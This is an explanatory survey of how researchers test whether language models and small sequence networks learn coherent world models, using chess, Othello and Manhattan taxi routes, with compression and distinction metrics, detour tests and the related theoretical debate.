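# Do language models learn the rules of their world? How coherent internal world models are tested, and where the tests find failures

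## What it means for a model to have a coherent world model

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on the shortest driving routes for taxi trips in Manhattan. The network gave near-perfect directions between pairs of points it had not seen together, but it almost always failed when they forced it to take an unplanned turn at about one step in ten, as street closures might.

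A network can predict sequences very well without having learned the rules that generate them. To find out whether it has learned the rules, researchers usually ask whether it has a *world model*, which is a representation, inside the trained network, of the situations that can arise in some domain and the rules for moving from one to the next. The answer matters to anyone who relies on the network, because one that scores well on familiar cases may still fail on unfamiliar ones.

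### What a language model learns from

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its training task is next-token prediction. After the network outputs its probabilities for a passage, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that really followed becomes a little more probable. Training repeats this over billions of tokens. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Nothing in the training task refers to rules or to a world, so if the network ends up with a model of either, that is because the model helped it to predict the next token.

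Tokens can represent chess moves or compass directions as well as words. Much of the evidence about world models comes from small networks of the same kind as language models, trained from scratch only on such sequences. Researchers have every training sequence and the complete rules, and they know that the network's training data contains no written explanation of those rules. A general pretrained model such as GPT-4 was trained on a large part of the internet, which includes written rules of chess, millions of games, and quite possibly the test problems with their solutions, so it is harder to tell why it answers correctly. Results from either kind of model do not necessarily apply to the other.

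### States, rules and what it takes to recover them

Suppose a car park has three spaces and a barrier that logs two events, "in" and "out". The number of cars inside is the car park's *state*, which is everything about the present situation that determines what can happen next. The cars' colours and order of arrival are not part of the state. A *transition rule* gives the new state for each state and event. For example, "in" changes the state from one car to two, but it cannot happen when there are already three cars inside. A *finite automaton* is a machine with finitely many states and fixed transition rules. The car park is a finite automaton with four states (zero to three cars), and Vafa and colleagues treat street maps, board games and some logic puzzles as finite automata with many more states.

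With an automaton in hand, "the model has learned the rules" gets an exact meaning. Call the automaton $W$ and the model $m$. For any state $q$, let $L^W(q)$ be the set of all sequences of events that the rules allow from there. For any history $s$, let $L^m(s)$ be the set of all sequences that the model can generate after it. On the definition that Vafa and colleagues give, the model recovers the rules if

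$$L^W(q) = L^m(s)$$

for every allowed state $q$ and every history $s$ that leads to it. After any history, in other words, the model can generate exactly those continuations that the rules allow. After the log "in, in, out" there is one car inside, so a model that has recovered the rules can continue with "in, in" and cannot continue with "in, in, in" or "out, out". After the much shorter log "in" it must have exactly the same options.

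Trained networks give almost every token some tiny probability, so the researchers count a continuation as possible only if the model gives each token in it a probability above a small threshold, 1% in the taxi study. The definition concerns which continuations are possible, not how likely they are, so a model that generates sequences in which cars leave far too often can still have recovered the rules.

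Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if its set of possible next tokens is right after every history. This is because a long sequence is legal exactly when each of its steps is legal. The equivalence requires perfect predictions, so a model can do well on tests of single next steps without having recovered the automaton. In a car park with three spaces, for example, both "in" and "out" are legal whether one car is inside or two. A model that confuses these two states makes no mistake on the next event. Its error appears one event later, when it lets two more cars into a car park with room for one.

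A world model is *coherent* if it treats sequences that lead to the same state alike and sequences that lead to different states differently. A model that recovers the rules is always coherent, since two histories that lead to the same $q$ must then have the same continuations. But a model can be coherent without recovering the rules. For example, one that always behaves as if the car park had four spaces is coherent but wrong about the world. The taxi network had a worse problem, because no possible map was consistent with its errors.

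This precision depends on describing the domain as a finite automaton. Vafa and colleagues say their main limitation is that many domains are more complicated than that or have rules that nobody has written down. In medicine or politics, no one can list the allowed continuations, so "coherent world model" has a less precise meaning there.

### Behaviour, representation and use

People who argue over whether a model has a world model often mean different things by the term. One meaning is behavioural and requires only that the model's outputs obey the rules. Rule recovery is the strict version of this standard, and it doesn't depend on what happens inside the network.

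Another sense is representation, where the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) encode the state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most careful definition of this sense. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. The robot's network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, turns the network's activations into the robot's position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a powerful enough decoder could compute the position itself, so its success would reveal little about the network.

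That restriction still lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add three conditions. They call a world model *learned* only if an equally simple function could not have read it straight from the input. Simple counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough map of geography, so finding geography inside a language model does not by itself show that the network computed it. They call a world model *emergent* only if the output the network is trained to produce does not already amount to the same information. For example, a network trained to label the sentiment of reviews will represent sentiment, so that representation is not emergent. They call a world model *causal* if it affects the network's behavior predictably. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the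 reviewer's sentiment. When the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones.

This definition covers only states. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could satisfy the definition without having learned the transition rules.

The third achievement is using the state for a task the model was not trained on, such as finding a new route after a detour. This is usually what people hope for when they talk about understanding, and it is the achievement that matters most once a system is deployed.

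A model can have any of these without the others. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. It would behave flawlessly without representing anything, and it would have nothing to apply to a changed game. A network can also represent the state without using it, because the part that computes the output may never use the part that holds the state. Millière and Buckner (2024), in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, an observer could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. The taxi networks are a real example, since a simple classifier could usually read the current intersection from their activations even where detours ruined the routes.

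A model's occasional error does not prove that it hasn't learned the rules. Millière and Buckner borrow from linguistics the distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what a system does on a given occasion. Sceptics normally use it to argue that good performance need not reflect competence, but poor performance need not reflect a lack of competence either. A person who knows the rules of chess can still make an illegal move when tired.

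### Simulators under the same name

Much recent work uses "world model" differently, to mean a system that engineers build to predict what an environment will do next. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a "language world model" is a text generator that receives the history of an interaction and an agent's latest action, and predicts what the agent will observe. If the agent types a command into a terminal, the generator writes what the terminal would print. The survey *World Models* (2026) discusses such text-based predictors alongside those that predict pixels. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the term for compressed models of how the physical world changes state, but warns that other authors use it for interactive or geometrically consistent video generators.

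In all these cases, "world model" names a product or a job. Whether the network has a coherent internal state is a separate question, and Li and colleagues note that some well-known systems called world models need not contain one in their sense. A generated video in Gary Marcus's June 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, illustrates the difference. Two men sit at a chessboard, and Black reaches across and slides one of his opponent's pawns sideways over several squares. The clip gets the men, the table and the pieces right but breaks the rules of chess.

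### Competing views of what models learn

The most optimistic view is that a network trained to predict well enough will learn the rules, because no other strategy works better. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas gave a version of this argument in 2022, and Millière and Buckner restate it in the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Text is evidence about whatever produced it, including its writers' beliefs and intentions, and storing those causes may be the most compact way to store a large amount of text. Someone continuing the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 does better to encode "primes" than to memorise the numbers. By the same reasoning, a network that has to predict many descriptions of falling and colliding objects may come to represent some physics. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also treats next-token prediction as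 implicit world modelling, and cites as evidence the representations of the board found in Othello-GPT, a network trained on move lists from games of Othello.

The proof about exact prediction supports this view at the limit, since a perfect predictor of an automaton has recovered its rules. Real networks have finite size and finite data, so they fall short of that limit. For them, a set of shortcuts may be easier to learn than the rules and almost as accurate, and the dispute is about the errors that remain. The strongest evidence against the view would be a network whose prediction errors keep shrinking with more parameters and more varied data, while it still treats the same state differently depending on the route to it. One incoherent network is not enough, because defenders of the view can argue that a larger one would be coherent.

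By contrast, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models cannot learn meaning because they train on linguistic form alone, according to the same survey. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them, and they argue that no amount of form contains that relation. Bender and other co-authors later introduced "stochastic parrots" as a slogan for this family of views.

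Bender and Koller's argument is about meaning and applies only partly to rules. In the car park, the legal sequences fix the states completely, so form leaves out nothing about the rules. The argument is stronger for ordinary language, where words refer to things outside the text. A model trained only on text would be evidence against the argument there if it could be shown to track and use the situation a text describes. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found internal traces of such situations in a language model, in one narrow domain and with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. Bender and Koller could reply that tracking a situation is still not grasping an intention, but the disagreement would then be more about the word "meaning" than about any experiment.

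Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a claim that is easier to test: language models extract correlations between bits of language and try to manage without a world model. By a world model he means a lasting, stable and updatable internal record of a set of entities, such as a database of people or the part of a video game that stores where everything is. His main example is chess. He says openings are so standardised that a player can get through them using statistics alone, but most positions are new by the middle of the game, and there the models get lost and start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game a reader sent him. He also quotes the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who got illegal moves within four and six moves from o3, a model that OpenAI trained to write out intermediate steps before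 it answers. After GPT-5 was released in August 2025, Marcus wrote that the problems persisted. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Marcus also stresses that nobody can point to where a language model stores its information about a given person, but this is weaker evidence than his chess examples. It shows that the model has no labelled data structure for that information, though a network could hold the same information in a form that takes work to find. Marcus himself accepts Othello as the one solid result of that kind he has seen. His position would be hard to defend if a general language model played long, unfamiliar games with no illegal moves and no outside program tracking the board, or if researchers found a board state in such a model that it reliably updated and used.

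Between these camps, some researchers expect partial, patchy models. Li and colleagues speculate that the best we can hope for in a general-purpose system is a *local* world model, which works in some contexts and not in others. They add that many networks may combine a world model with heuristics, rules of thumb that give right answers in common cases without using the full state. Later analyses of Othello-GPT found both in the same network. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) similarly finds in the literature both real evidence of internal structure and failures to track states over several steps. The Astral Codex Ten essay *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* suggests that humans, too, may have only messy habits of thought that approximate a world model when they work well.

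This view is probably the easiest to hold and the hardest to refute, since nearly any mixture of successes and failures fits it. To be testable, it has to predict where the patches of coherence are, for instance that a model will be coherent where its training data were dense and varied and incoherent elsewhere. Failures unrelated to the training data would then count against it, as would a general-purpose model that stayed coherent in domains that were rare in its training data.

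Millière and Buckner doubt that the question has one answer until its terms are defined, because "world model" has several interpretations and there is no standard method for finding out whether a language model has one. They reject the argument that a model "only" predicts the next token. They call this the re-description fallacy, because it restates what the system does and leaves open how the system does it, which is the point in dispute. They hold that memorisation alone cannot explain what language models do, and they count the board-game networks as compelling evidence that prediction can produce a world model in a very simple domain. They are more guarded about larger models. In one experiment they discuss, GPT-4 had to write a working text game for a new task after seeing one example game. It succeeded in 28% of cases, and in 57% when it could correct itself from error messages. Millière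 and Buckner treat this as very tentative evidence that the model represents how the objects in the game interact.

Their view can also be tested. If the choice of definition matters as much as they think, tests of behaviour, representation and use should sometimes give conflicting results for the same network. If the three kinds of test agreed on every model examined, the choice of definition would make no practical difference, and the argument over terms could stop. These tests have already given conflicting results for the taxi networks.

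## Choosing a domain with known rules and checking for legal moves

A tester must already know the rules of a domain to check whether a network has learned them. This excludes most of what people ask language models about, so the tests use games, maps, puzzles and simulated physics. In these domains, a short program can work out what may follow any sequence of steps and check millions of predictions without a human judge. It can also generate as much training data as needed, or build sequences for a particular test, such as two sequences of chess moves that end in the same position.

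Chess is a common choice because a list of moves determines the position exactly, as *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, notes. The game is also too big to memorise. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) cite an old estimate of about 10^43 possible positions in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. Vafa and colleagues used Othello and seating puzzles alongside their Manhattan street map, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) added positions on a line and planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

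| Domain | State | Source of the true rules | Ease of generating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Pieces on the board, side to move, castling rights | Rulebook | Easy: random legal play, or millions of recorded games |
| Othello | Black, white or empty for each of 64 squares, side to move | Rulebook | Easy: random legal play, but far fewer expert games |
| Manhattan streets | Current intersection and destination | Map with 4,580 intersections | Moderate: needs the map, trip endpoints and route-finding software |
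| Positions on a line | Current place on the line | The tester's own definition | Very easy |
| Planetary orbits | Relative positions, relative velocities, masses | Newton's laws | Easy, by simulation |
| Seating puzzles | All seatings that still fit the statements so far | Logic | Easy, for small puzzles |

Planetary orbits differ from the other domains because positions and velocities vary continuously. The domain is therefore not a finite automaton, and a predicted position is more or less accurate rather than legal or illegal. Orbits need a different kind of test, such as retraining the network on a small new task.

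### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal, and a player who has no legal move passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

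An Othello transcript lists only the squares on which the players put their discs. A network that reads transcripts therefore needs only 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and none of them indicates a disc's colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the last few moves are not enough to work out where the next disc can legally go.

### Choosing the network and its training data

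Training a network from scratch keeps written rules out of its training data and takes a modest amount of computing time. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters, each taking between 70 minutes and 37 hours on a single graphics processor. All 24 use the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and they name this reliance on one architecture as their main limitation.

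Existing language models are the ones people use, but the wording of the prompt can change what a test of them measures. *ChessArena* (2025) compares how often models choose legal moves with and without a list of the legal moves in the prompt. One small model, Qwen3-8B, was fine-tuned on chess (trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset). It chose a legal move 96.9% of the time with the list and 66.3% without it. A program that picks from the list at random would score 100%, so only the 66.3% is evidence of how well the model knows the rules.

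Failures are also hard to interpret. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models played against an opponent that moved at random. The rate of instruction-following errors was 71.9% for ordinary models and 24.4% for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such an error does not necessarily mean that a model is ignorant of chess, since it can apply the rules correctly and still reply in a format that the software rejects.

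The tester must also choose between records of expert play and games of random legal moves. Expert games are realistic, but they contain few bad moves. A network that learns from them by next-token prediction can't easily tell a bad move from an illegal one, because its training data rarely contains either. Random games contain every kind of legal move, so the absence of a move is better evidence that the rules forbid it.

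In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found that Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time after training on championship games and 0.01% of the time after training on random ones. The amount of data may explain some of this difference, since there were only about 140,000 championship games in all, against 20 million random games for training.

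The chess networks of Balogh and Jelasity allow a fairer comparison between random and human games as training data. Networks trained on 500,000 games made legal moves 96.3% of the time when the games were random and 96.4% when they were high-quality human games. With ten million random games or 16 million human games, the rate rose to about 99.9%. The amount of data mattered much more than the kind on this measure, although random data help on tests that look beyond the next move.

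### Keeping memorised sequences out of the test

If the test repeats sequences from the training data, a network can pass by reciting them. The simplest precaution is to hold back a random sample of whole games, but this is weak in chess because many games share an opening. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues therefore tested on 1,000 partial games that did not occur in the training data (*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, 2021). For the taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues used different origin-destination pairs in training and test, though a test route could still follow streets that appeared in training routes.

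Othello has four possible opening moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games, none of which began with one of those moves, C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the network's error rate was still only 0.02%. Memorised sequences cannot explain this result, because none of the test sequences were in the training data. Some of the same positions may have come up in training, since different orders of play can lead to the same board, but the network is never shown the boards themselves.

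None of this works for a pretrained model whose training data are secret, so Pleiss and colleagues estimated familiarity instead. They used three groups of 500 positions. The familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the intermediate group, they played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that was in the database. For the unfamiliar group, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, and excluded impossible arrangements.

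All the models tested, from GPT-3.5 (2023) to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), proposed illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar. The prompt contained the full position, so the models were misapplying the rules rather than losing track of a game. Part of the rise may occur because randomly scattered pieces often leave the player to move in check, which makes few moves legal. The researchers ran Claude and Gemini at their lowest reasoning settings, so the result is weaker evidence about what these models do with more time to reason.

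### The legal-move test

The tester cuts a held-out sequence at some point, gives the network everything before the cut, and checks whether the network's top-ranked next token is legal. The score is the share of these top predictions that are legal. As a baseline, an untrained Othello-GPT chose an illegal square 93.29% of the time.

Toshniwal and colleagues introduced chess as a test of this kind, and their choice of notation made the test more informative. Chess books write "Nf3" for "knight to f3", which names the piece. The researchers instead used a notation from chess programs that gives only the starting and ending squares, so the same move becomes "g1f3", without identifying the piece as a knight. A tester can therefore give a network the game so far plus a starting square and see where it moves the piece. To choose legal moves reliably, the network has to keep track of which piece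 is on that square and which pieces block its way.

When the network was given the starting square of the piece that the player moved next, its top-ranked ending square was legal in 74.0% of cases after training on the smallest of three sets of games, 92.9% after the middle one and 97.7% after the largest. The player's move is often easy to guess, for example when it recaptures a piece, so the researchers also gave the network the starting square of a piece that could have moved but did not. The share of legal predictions then fell to 91.9%.

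The network scored 85.6% on a stricter measure called R-precision. If a piece has five legal destinations, R-precision is the share of the network's top five predictions that are legal. The network was therefore noticeably worse at listing all the legal squares than at finding one of them.

### Why a nearly perfect score can mean little

Checking single moves makes sense because Vafa and colleagues proved that a model has recovered the rules if and only if its possible next tokens are exactly the legal ones after every history. The legal-move test checks much less, since it looks only at the top token after a sample of histories. A model that gave all its probability to one legal move in every position would pass, even though it would miss most legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity separate the two requirements. A model is *sound* if the move it chooses is legal after every legal history, and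 *complete* if it can also produce every legal sequence. They test only for soundness, because learning from examples cannot in general guarantee both. Legal examples alone don't show whether a sequence missing from them is forbidden or just rare.

The equivalence also requires perfect predictions. Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how much a model can miss despite an almost perfect score. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and $n$ rows, and each disc falls to the lowest free space in its column. The game continues until the grid is full, even if a player gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

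Now take a model that ignores the history and always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7. Let the grid have 1,000 rows. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, which makes $1001^7$ states. No column is full if every count is between 0 and 999, which is true of $1000^7$ states. The share of states in which every column is open is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

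In those 99.3% of states the model cannot make an illegal move. In most of the others only one column is full, so a random pick is legal six times out of seven. Averaged over all states, weighted equally, the pick is legal with probability 1000/1001, or about 99.9%, even though the model contains no information about the board. On a grid with six rows, as in the ordinary game, the same model would score 6/7, or about 86%.

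Checking several moves ahead helps only if the tester looks far enough. If every column on the tall grid holds fewer than 500 discs, any sequence of the next 500 moves is legal, so a test of 500 moves or fewer cannot tell two such positions apart by which moves are legal.

Chess networks do far better than this blind guesser, but they also make errors that their scores don't show. The networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained on their largest datasets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on unseen games. The researchers then had each network play Black against a program that always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

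The network trained on ten million random games, whose moves had been 99.86% legal in the ordinary test, failed in 97.2% of 1,000 games. It made an illegal move in 44.5% of the games, and in the other failures it got the end of the game wrong.

The program forced errors less often against the network trained on 16 million human games when play began from openings in its training data. When play began after 20 random legal moves instead, it forced an error in 66.7% of games, 28 percentage points more than with the familiar openings. After 60 random moves, the rate was 86.4%, 48 points higher than with the familiar openings. The ordinary test did not reveal this weakness because its held-out games came from the same source as the training games and so rarely contained unusual positions.

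### Interpreting a pass or a fail

One illegal top prediction after a legal history proves that a network has not fully recovered the rules, but the network may still represent the board, tracking most of the pieces and losing track of one. How much a failure matters also depends on the length of the task. If a chess network makes legal moves 99.85% of the time and its errors are independent, about one in ten 70-move games will contain an illegal move.

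Passing the legal-move test shows only that the network's preferred move is nearly always legal after histories like those in the test and, if the held-out set is well made, that the network isn't reciting games. To conclude that it tracks the state of the game, a tester has to know how well a model could score without doing so. In cumulative Connect-4, such a model could score 99.9%, so a high score there is no evidence of tracking. Othello-GPT's 99.99% is much better evidence, because the untrained network made legal moves only 6.7% of the time. But the untrained network is a weak baseline, and a guesser that knew only which squares were empty would probably beat it.

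*Chess-World-Model* avoids this problem by requiring the complete position after every move, which is almost impossible to get right by guessing. But it trains networks on the positions themselves, so its scores measure how well an architecture can learn to track a state when the training data include it. They don't show whether a network trained only to predict moves would learn to do the same.

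## Comparing sequences that reach the same state or different states

A test that checks only the next move cannot distinguish two states with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore test coherence directly, using pairs of sequences that lead either to the same state or to different states. They compare the continuations that a network allows after each sequence.

### A theorem about telling states apart

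In a simple game, a counter moves along a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It always starts at position 3, and each token, "left" or "right", moves it one step. The state is the counter's position. Only "right" is legal at position 1 and only "left" at position 5, while both moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4.

A tester who looks only at the next move cannot tell position 2 from position 3. The sequence "left, left" distinguishes them because it leads from position 3 to position 1, whereas from position 2 the second step would take the counter off the line.

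The Myhill-Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s, guarantees that such a sequence exists. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. A finite automaton can describe the rules if and only if there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group. So for any two of its states, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. The theorem doesn't limit the length of this continuation, which can take hundreds of moves in the tall Connect-4 grid.

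### Boundaries, precision and recall

The *boundary* from state $q_1$ to state $q_2$ is the set of sequences that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and that separate the two only at their last step. In symbols,

$$B^W(q_1,q_2)=\{x_1\dots x_k \in L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2) \;:\; x_1\dots x_j \in L^W(q_1)\cap L^W(q_2)\ \text{for all } j<k\},$$

where $L^W(q)$ is again the set of sequences that the rules allow from $q$. On the line, the boundary from position 3 to position 2 contains "left, left". It also contains longer sequences that wander first, such as "right, left, left, left". The order of the states matters, because the boundary from 2 to 3 contains "right, right, right" instead.

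A network has boundaries too. For two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$, its boundary $B^m(s_1,s_2)$ has the same definition, with the network's own sets of continuations, $L^m(s_1)$ and $L^m(s_2)$, in place of the true ones. Two fractions compare the network's boundary with the true one:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B^W(q_1,q_2)\cap (L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W(q_1,q_2)|}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|B^m(s_1,s_2)\cap (L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m(s_1,s_2)|}$$

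Recall is the share of the true separating sequences that also separate the two histories for the network. Precision is the share of the network's separating sequences that actually separate the two states.

The *distinction* test uses pairs of histories that lead to different states and measures both precision and recall. The *compression* test uses pairs that lead to the same state. The true boundary for these pairs is empty, so recall is undefined and every sequence in the network's boundary is an error. Compression precision for each pair is therefore 1 if the network's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

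As before, a network accepts a continuation only if every token in it clears the probability threshold $\epsilon$, which is 0.01 in the main results. A taxi route has too many possible continuations to check them all, so the compression test uses a sample. It draws 30 complete continuations that the network accepts after one history in a pair and checks whether the network also accepts them after the other. A single rejection makes the score for that pair 0. More samples could only reveal more errors, so the published compression scores are, if anything, too high. The recall test covers true separating sequences of up to five steps.

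### Three models on the line

Take a model that gives "left" and "right" a probability of 1/2 each, whatever has happened. If the counter moves at random among its legal moves, it spends an eighth of its time at each end in the long run and a quarter at each of the three inner positions. The model's guess is always legal at the inner positions and legal half the time at the ends, so the share of legal moves is

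$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=87.5\%.$$

A model that accepts every continuation after every history has a distinction recall of 0, because no sequence separates any two histories. Its compression precision is still a perfect 1 because it treats all histories alike, so a compression score means little without a distinction score.

A second model forbids "left" after two lefts in a row and "right" after two rights in a row. This heuristic is reasonable because two lefts from the start take the counter to the end of the line. But the histories "left" and "right, left, left" both lead to position 2, and the model accepts another "left" only after the first, so it scores 0 on compression for this pair.

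Suppose a model tracks the counter perfectly, but on a line of six positions, with an extra one on the right. It passes every compression test. It also correctly separates position 3 from position 2 with "left, left". But it fails in the other direction because it accepts "right, right, right" from both positions, and its recall there is 0 for sequences of up to five steps. Like the model that gave the car park a fourth space, this one is coherent but wrong, and only the distinction test detects its error.

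### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The training sequences use the start and end points of 2014 taxi trips in Manhattan, placed on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. A state is the current intersection together with the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

They built three sets of routes. The first contains the shortest route for each trip, 2.9 million in all. For the second, they made 50 versions of the map, each with random "traffic" added to the length of every street, and found the shortest routes in each, which gave 31 million "noisy" shortest routes. The third contains 91 million random walks. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns for up to 100 steps, and the place where it ends is recorded as its destination.

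By ordinary standards, all three networks had learned the city's streets. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. The networks also scored high on the older tests. In the table, "probe" is the share of cases in which a small classifier could identify the current intersection from the network's activations.

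| Network | Legal next turn | Probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two networks trained on shortest paths failed both new tests. The random-walk network almost always separated different states, but it failed the compression test for half of the states because it also separated histories that lead to the same state. It scored 100% on compression when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, so its errors appear only further along the route. The shortest-path network did worse on compression at intersections with more two-way streets.

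The networks differed in size and amount of training data as well as in the kind of data. The random-walk network had 1.5 billion parameters and 4.7 billion training tokens, while the shortest-path network had 89 million parameters and 120 million tokens. The noisy-path network was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path network, yet it scored about the same as the shortest-path network. Size and amount of data alone therefore do not explain the gap in scores, although the random-walk network had nearly three times as many tokens as the noisy-path network.

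### Drawing the map that the routes imply

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. Their program starts with the real intersections and no streets, and reads 6,400 generated routes turn by turn. It draws a real street whenever one fits the turn. Otherwise, it adds a false street to a nearby intersection, choosing the one that allows the longest run of later turns. In the main version, each intersection may have at most four streets leaving it, all in different directions, and no street may be longer than half a mile. The procedure favours the network because it adds a false street only when no real one fits.

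Even so, the map from the random-walk network contains streets labelled "northwest" that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map. When the researchers allowed eight streets per intersection, each up to a mile long, it still could not fit 1,323.

A network that had learned the right map might still make occasional mistakes. To check whether such mistakes could produce an incoherent map, the researchers took correct routes and changed a direction at random in 20% of them, matching the random-walk network's share of invalid routes in this exercise. The map drawn from the corrupted routes was much closer to the real map than the network's was. The network's error rate was high because the researchers chose origins and destinations at random. When they chose them as in the training data, more than 95% of routes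 were valid, but the maps were similarly incoherent.

This control rules out isolated mistakes, but the network could still have learned the right streets and sometimes lose track of its location. Its later turns would then fit a different part of the city, and the program would draw a false street to connect the two parts. This would still be a failure to track the state, but it would not mean the network had learned a false map.

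### Detours

A driver who knows the city can recover from a closed street. In the detour test, the network writes a route turn by turn, and at each turn there is a fixed probability that the researchers replace its choice. A "random" detour is a randomly chosen legal turn, and an "adversarial" detour is the legal turn that the network ranks lowest. The researchers allow a detour only if the network can still reach the destination within the length limit. These are the shares of routes that stayed valid:

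| Network | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
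| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

By a rough calculation, the fall from 0.99 to 0.69 means that nearly every route with even one detour failed. Routes in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns. At a detour rate of 1% per turn, a route of that length has a 68% chance of containing no detour, almost the same as the 69% of routes that stayed valid.

Vafa and colleagues take it as support for their metrics that the random-walk network does best both on them and with detours. But agreement across only three networks is weak evidence. The random-walk network also had an advantage with detours, because routes full of arbitrary turns resemble its training data but nothing in the shortest-path data. Although it failed the compression test for half of the states, it handled detours at one turn in ten without a measurable drop in performance, so many of its compression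 errors must have had little effect on its routes.

Balogh and Jelasity found adversarial detours to be a weak attack on their chess networks when the networks always chose the most probable token. Against the network trained on ten million random games, detours led to a failure in 51.6% of games, compared with 67.3% for random moves and 97.2% for their program that steers towards illegal replies. Their explanation is that most moves a network ranks very low are practically random from its point of view. When the network instead picked at random among its four most probable tokens, detours caused failures in 94.4% of games and random moves in 70.3%. A network's resistance to detours can therefore depend on how its tokens are chosen.

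### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also applied the two tests to both versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

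The detour test ranked the two networks in the same order. With random detours at 10% of moves, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed valid, compared with 5% of the championship network's. The random-game network comes closer to recovering its rules than any of the taxi networks does.

But its compression score covers only part of the game. To find two histories for the same board, the researchers simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that occurred in at least two of them. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from the opening. The score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence about the middle of a game, where many more discs have changed colour. Testing on random games also favours the network trained on random games.

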